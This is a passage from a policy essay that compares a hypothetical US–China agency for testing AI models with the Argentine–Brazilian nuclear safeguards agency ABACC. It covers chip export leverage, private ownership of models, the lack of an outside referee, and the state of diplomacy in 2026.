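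The American lead in chips could also be part of a bargain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes countries as accepting nuclear safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar exchange for AI, in which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This exchange would appeal less to China if it no longer wanted American chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own supply.

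Argentina and Brazil's lack of nuclear weapons is a harder advantage to replace. ABACC could cover all nuclear material in both countries because neither had an arsenal to hide. The United States and China may each have powerful models that the other has never seen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. If each government chose which models to submit, the agency could pass every one without seeing the most dangerous models. An agreement would therefore have to cover unreleased models, and inspectors would need chip accounting to look for undeclared ones.

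### Companies own the models

The main nuclear plants that ABACC inspected in its early years belonged to the two states or their armed forces, so a president could order them to admit inspectors. Private companies, however, own most leading AI models. Csernatoni (2026) observes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that these companies have considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny.

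Companies have also made promises that governments haven't. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made commitments about slowing AI development. Experts assessed these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A company's promise doesn't bind its government, and a new chief executive may be able to drop it.

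Private ownership hasn't prevented inspections elsewhere. The IAEA inspects privately owned power stations in Japan, because the government accepted safeguards and requires its companies to comply. The inspectors who enforce the global ban on chemical weapons visit private chemical factories, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats their work as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. The United States would need a law or licence condition requiring developers to submit their models, with compensation if the agency leaked them.

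Governments would also deal with relatively few companies. Belfield estimates that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. He adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list.

Some developers might welcome a joint agency, because one trusted test could cost less than a dozen separate ones when they want to reassure foreign governments about their models. But they would probably resist if the test could delay a profitable release, and they might have more influence in Washington than the agency.

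### No IAEA to check the checkers

The IAEA gives outsiders a reason to believe ABACC, whose two members could otherwise agree to ignore each other's violations. An AI agency would have no equivalent of the IAEA.

The lack of an outside inspector like the IAEA may matter less to the United States and China than to other countries. Argentina and Brazil were friendly enough that they could plausibly have colluded, whereas American officials would probably be eager to expose cheating by a Chinese developer, and Chinese officials to expose cheating by an American one. The two rivals would therefore do some of the checking that the IAEA does in the nuclear case. Other countries would have less reason for confidence, because both powers might prefer to play down a danger that threatened their AI exports.

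The agency would also lack an outside referee. If its officers disagreed about a broken seal, nobody could order a government to take urgent action, as the IAEA's Board can. The treaty could partly make up for this by naming a neutral technical umpire in advance and letting a third country install its own recorder on the machine's data cable.

Belfield expects a global AI agency to develop in stages. National institutes would begin by testing models and working more closely together, then agree on safeguards and monitor them, and finally try inspecting data centres. He thinks building such institutions may take years or decades, but a bilateral agency needn't wait that long. Euratom began in the same year as the IAEA, and the two worked out how to share inspections later.

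### How far have Washington and Beijing got?

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed on general principles and ways to talk, but not on any inspections.

Even agreeing on principles has been slow. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says it took "a year of grinding diplomacy" before Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says the summit started to build institutions for dealing with the two countries' shared vulnerabilities.

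In September, American and Chinese officials held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls their first AI dialogue, as part of trade negotiations. Days later, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

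In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But he found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

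ABACC's directors told Dunlap that founding the agency required technical alignment, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. The United States and China don't yet meet any of these conditions, though they have made some progress on confidence.

The United States and China may not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to "artificial intelligence". Argentine and Brazilian engineers spent years agreeing on how to classify nuclear material and facilities before their governments founded ABACC. There is no public sign of an American and Chinese working group doing the same for models, chips or tests, and trade negotiators are unlikely to do this work.

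Unofficial contacts are more encouraging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip on which three experts discussed the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI. One of them brought technical ideas about monitoring AI systems from within. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* has one American and one Chinese author and discusses steps that both countries could take. Such contacts are useful, but Argentine and Brazilian specialists met regularly with official support, and their governments adopted the results.

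The incident channel could build confidence, much as Argentina and Brazil did by telling each other about their enrichment announcements in advance. Those messages contained specific and sensitive news, however, and the channel's value will depend on whether anyone uses it to report something embarrassing. Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement and talked about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks in the same interview.

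The dispute over chips resembles the one over the Itaipu dam, but so far it hasn't stopped the AI talks. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on a Monday, and Trump and Xi still met that Thursday. In 1974, by contrast, Brazil's president put off nuclear talks because of the dam. But Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute, and the American and Chinese governments show little sign of doing the same with chips.

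The United States and China are furthest from meeting the condition on inspections. Both declined to join even a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at an international summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Neither has publicly offered to let the other test one of its leading models. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't require inspections, and it would be very hard to check, because a foreign inspector can't stand in a command centre to see whether a human made the decision.

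The United States may also have a reason not to want inspections. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. Washington could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law. China also has little reason to accept an agreement that would freeze it in second place.

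An agency may still be possible. Dunlap writes that in the 1970s, Argentine and Brazilian officials would have called something like ABACC "illusory at best". The two countries founded it 12 years after settling the dam dispute. But AI is developing much faster than nuclear technology did, so the United States and China may not have that long.

### Which differences matter most?

The table ranks the differences by how much trouble they would cause for an agency that looked after test hardware.

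| Difference from the nuclear case | Effect on an agency like ABACC |
|---|---|
| Neither government has agreed to inspections | Defeats it for now |
| Copied weights leave no gap | Defeats any attempt to account for weights, but not a joint test |
| A leak of weights can't be undone | Requires a design that prevents leaks |
| Each government may hide its strongest models | Requires rules for internal models, and chip accounting |
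| There is no IAEA | Requires an umpire and outside observers |
| Inspectors could take secrets to a competitor | Requires staff from outside the AI companies |
| The United States leads in chips | Requires identical hardware in both countries |
| Companies own the models | Raises the cost, through new laws and compensation |
| Chips and models change quickly | Raises the cost, through new equipment and repeated checks |

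The first difference in the table is political and could disappear. Brazil went from rejecting mutual inspections to accepting them in only five years, and a serious AI accident might change minds faster. The copying problem is permanent, so negotiators should not ask an agency to certify that nobody has an undeclared copy of a model.

The irreversibility of leaks is the hardest difference to classify. If engineers can build a machine that protects the weights against a rival government, it requires only a change in design, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough. If nobody can build such a machine, this difference, too, would make the agency unworkable, at least for the most valuable models. The two governments could still begin with older models whose weights they could risk leaking, or with models anybody can already download, and let their best engineers try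 to break into the machine.
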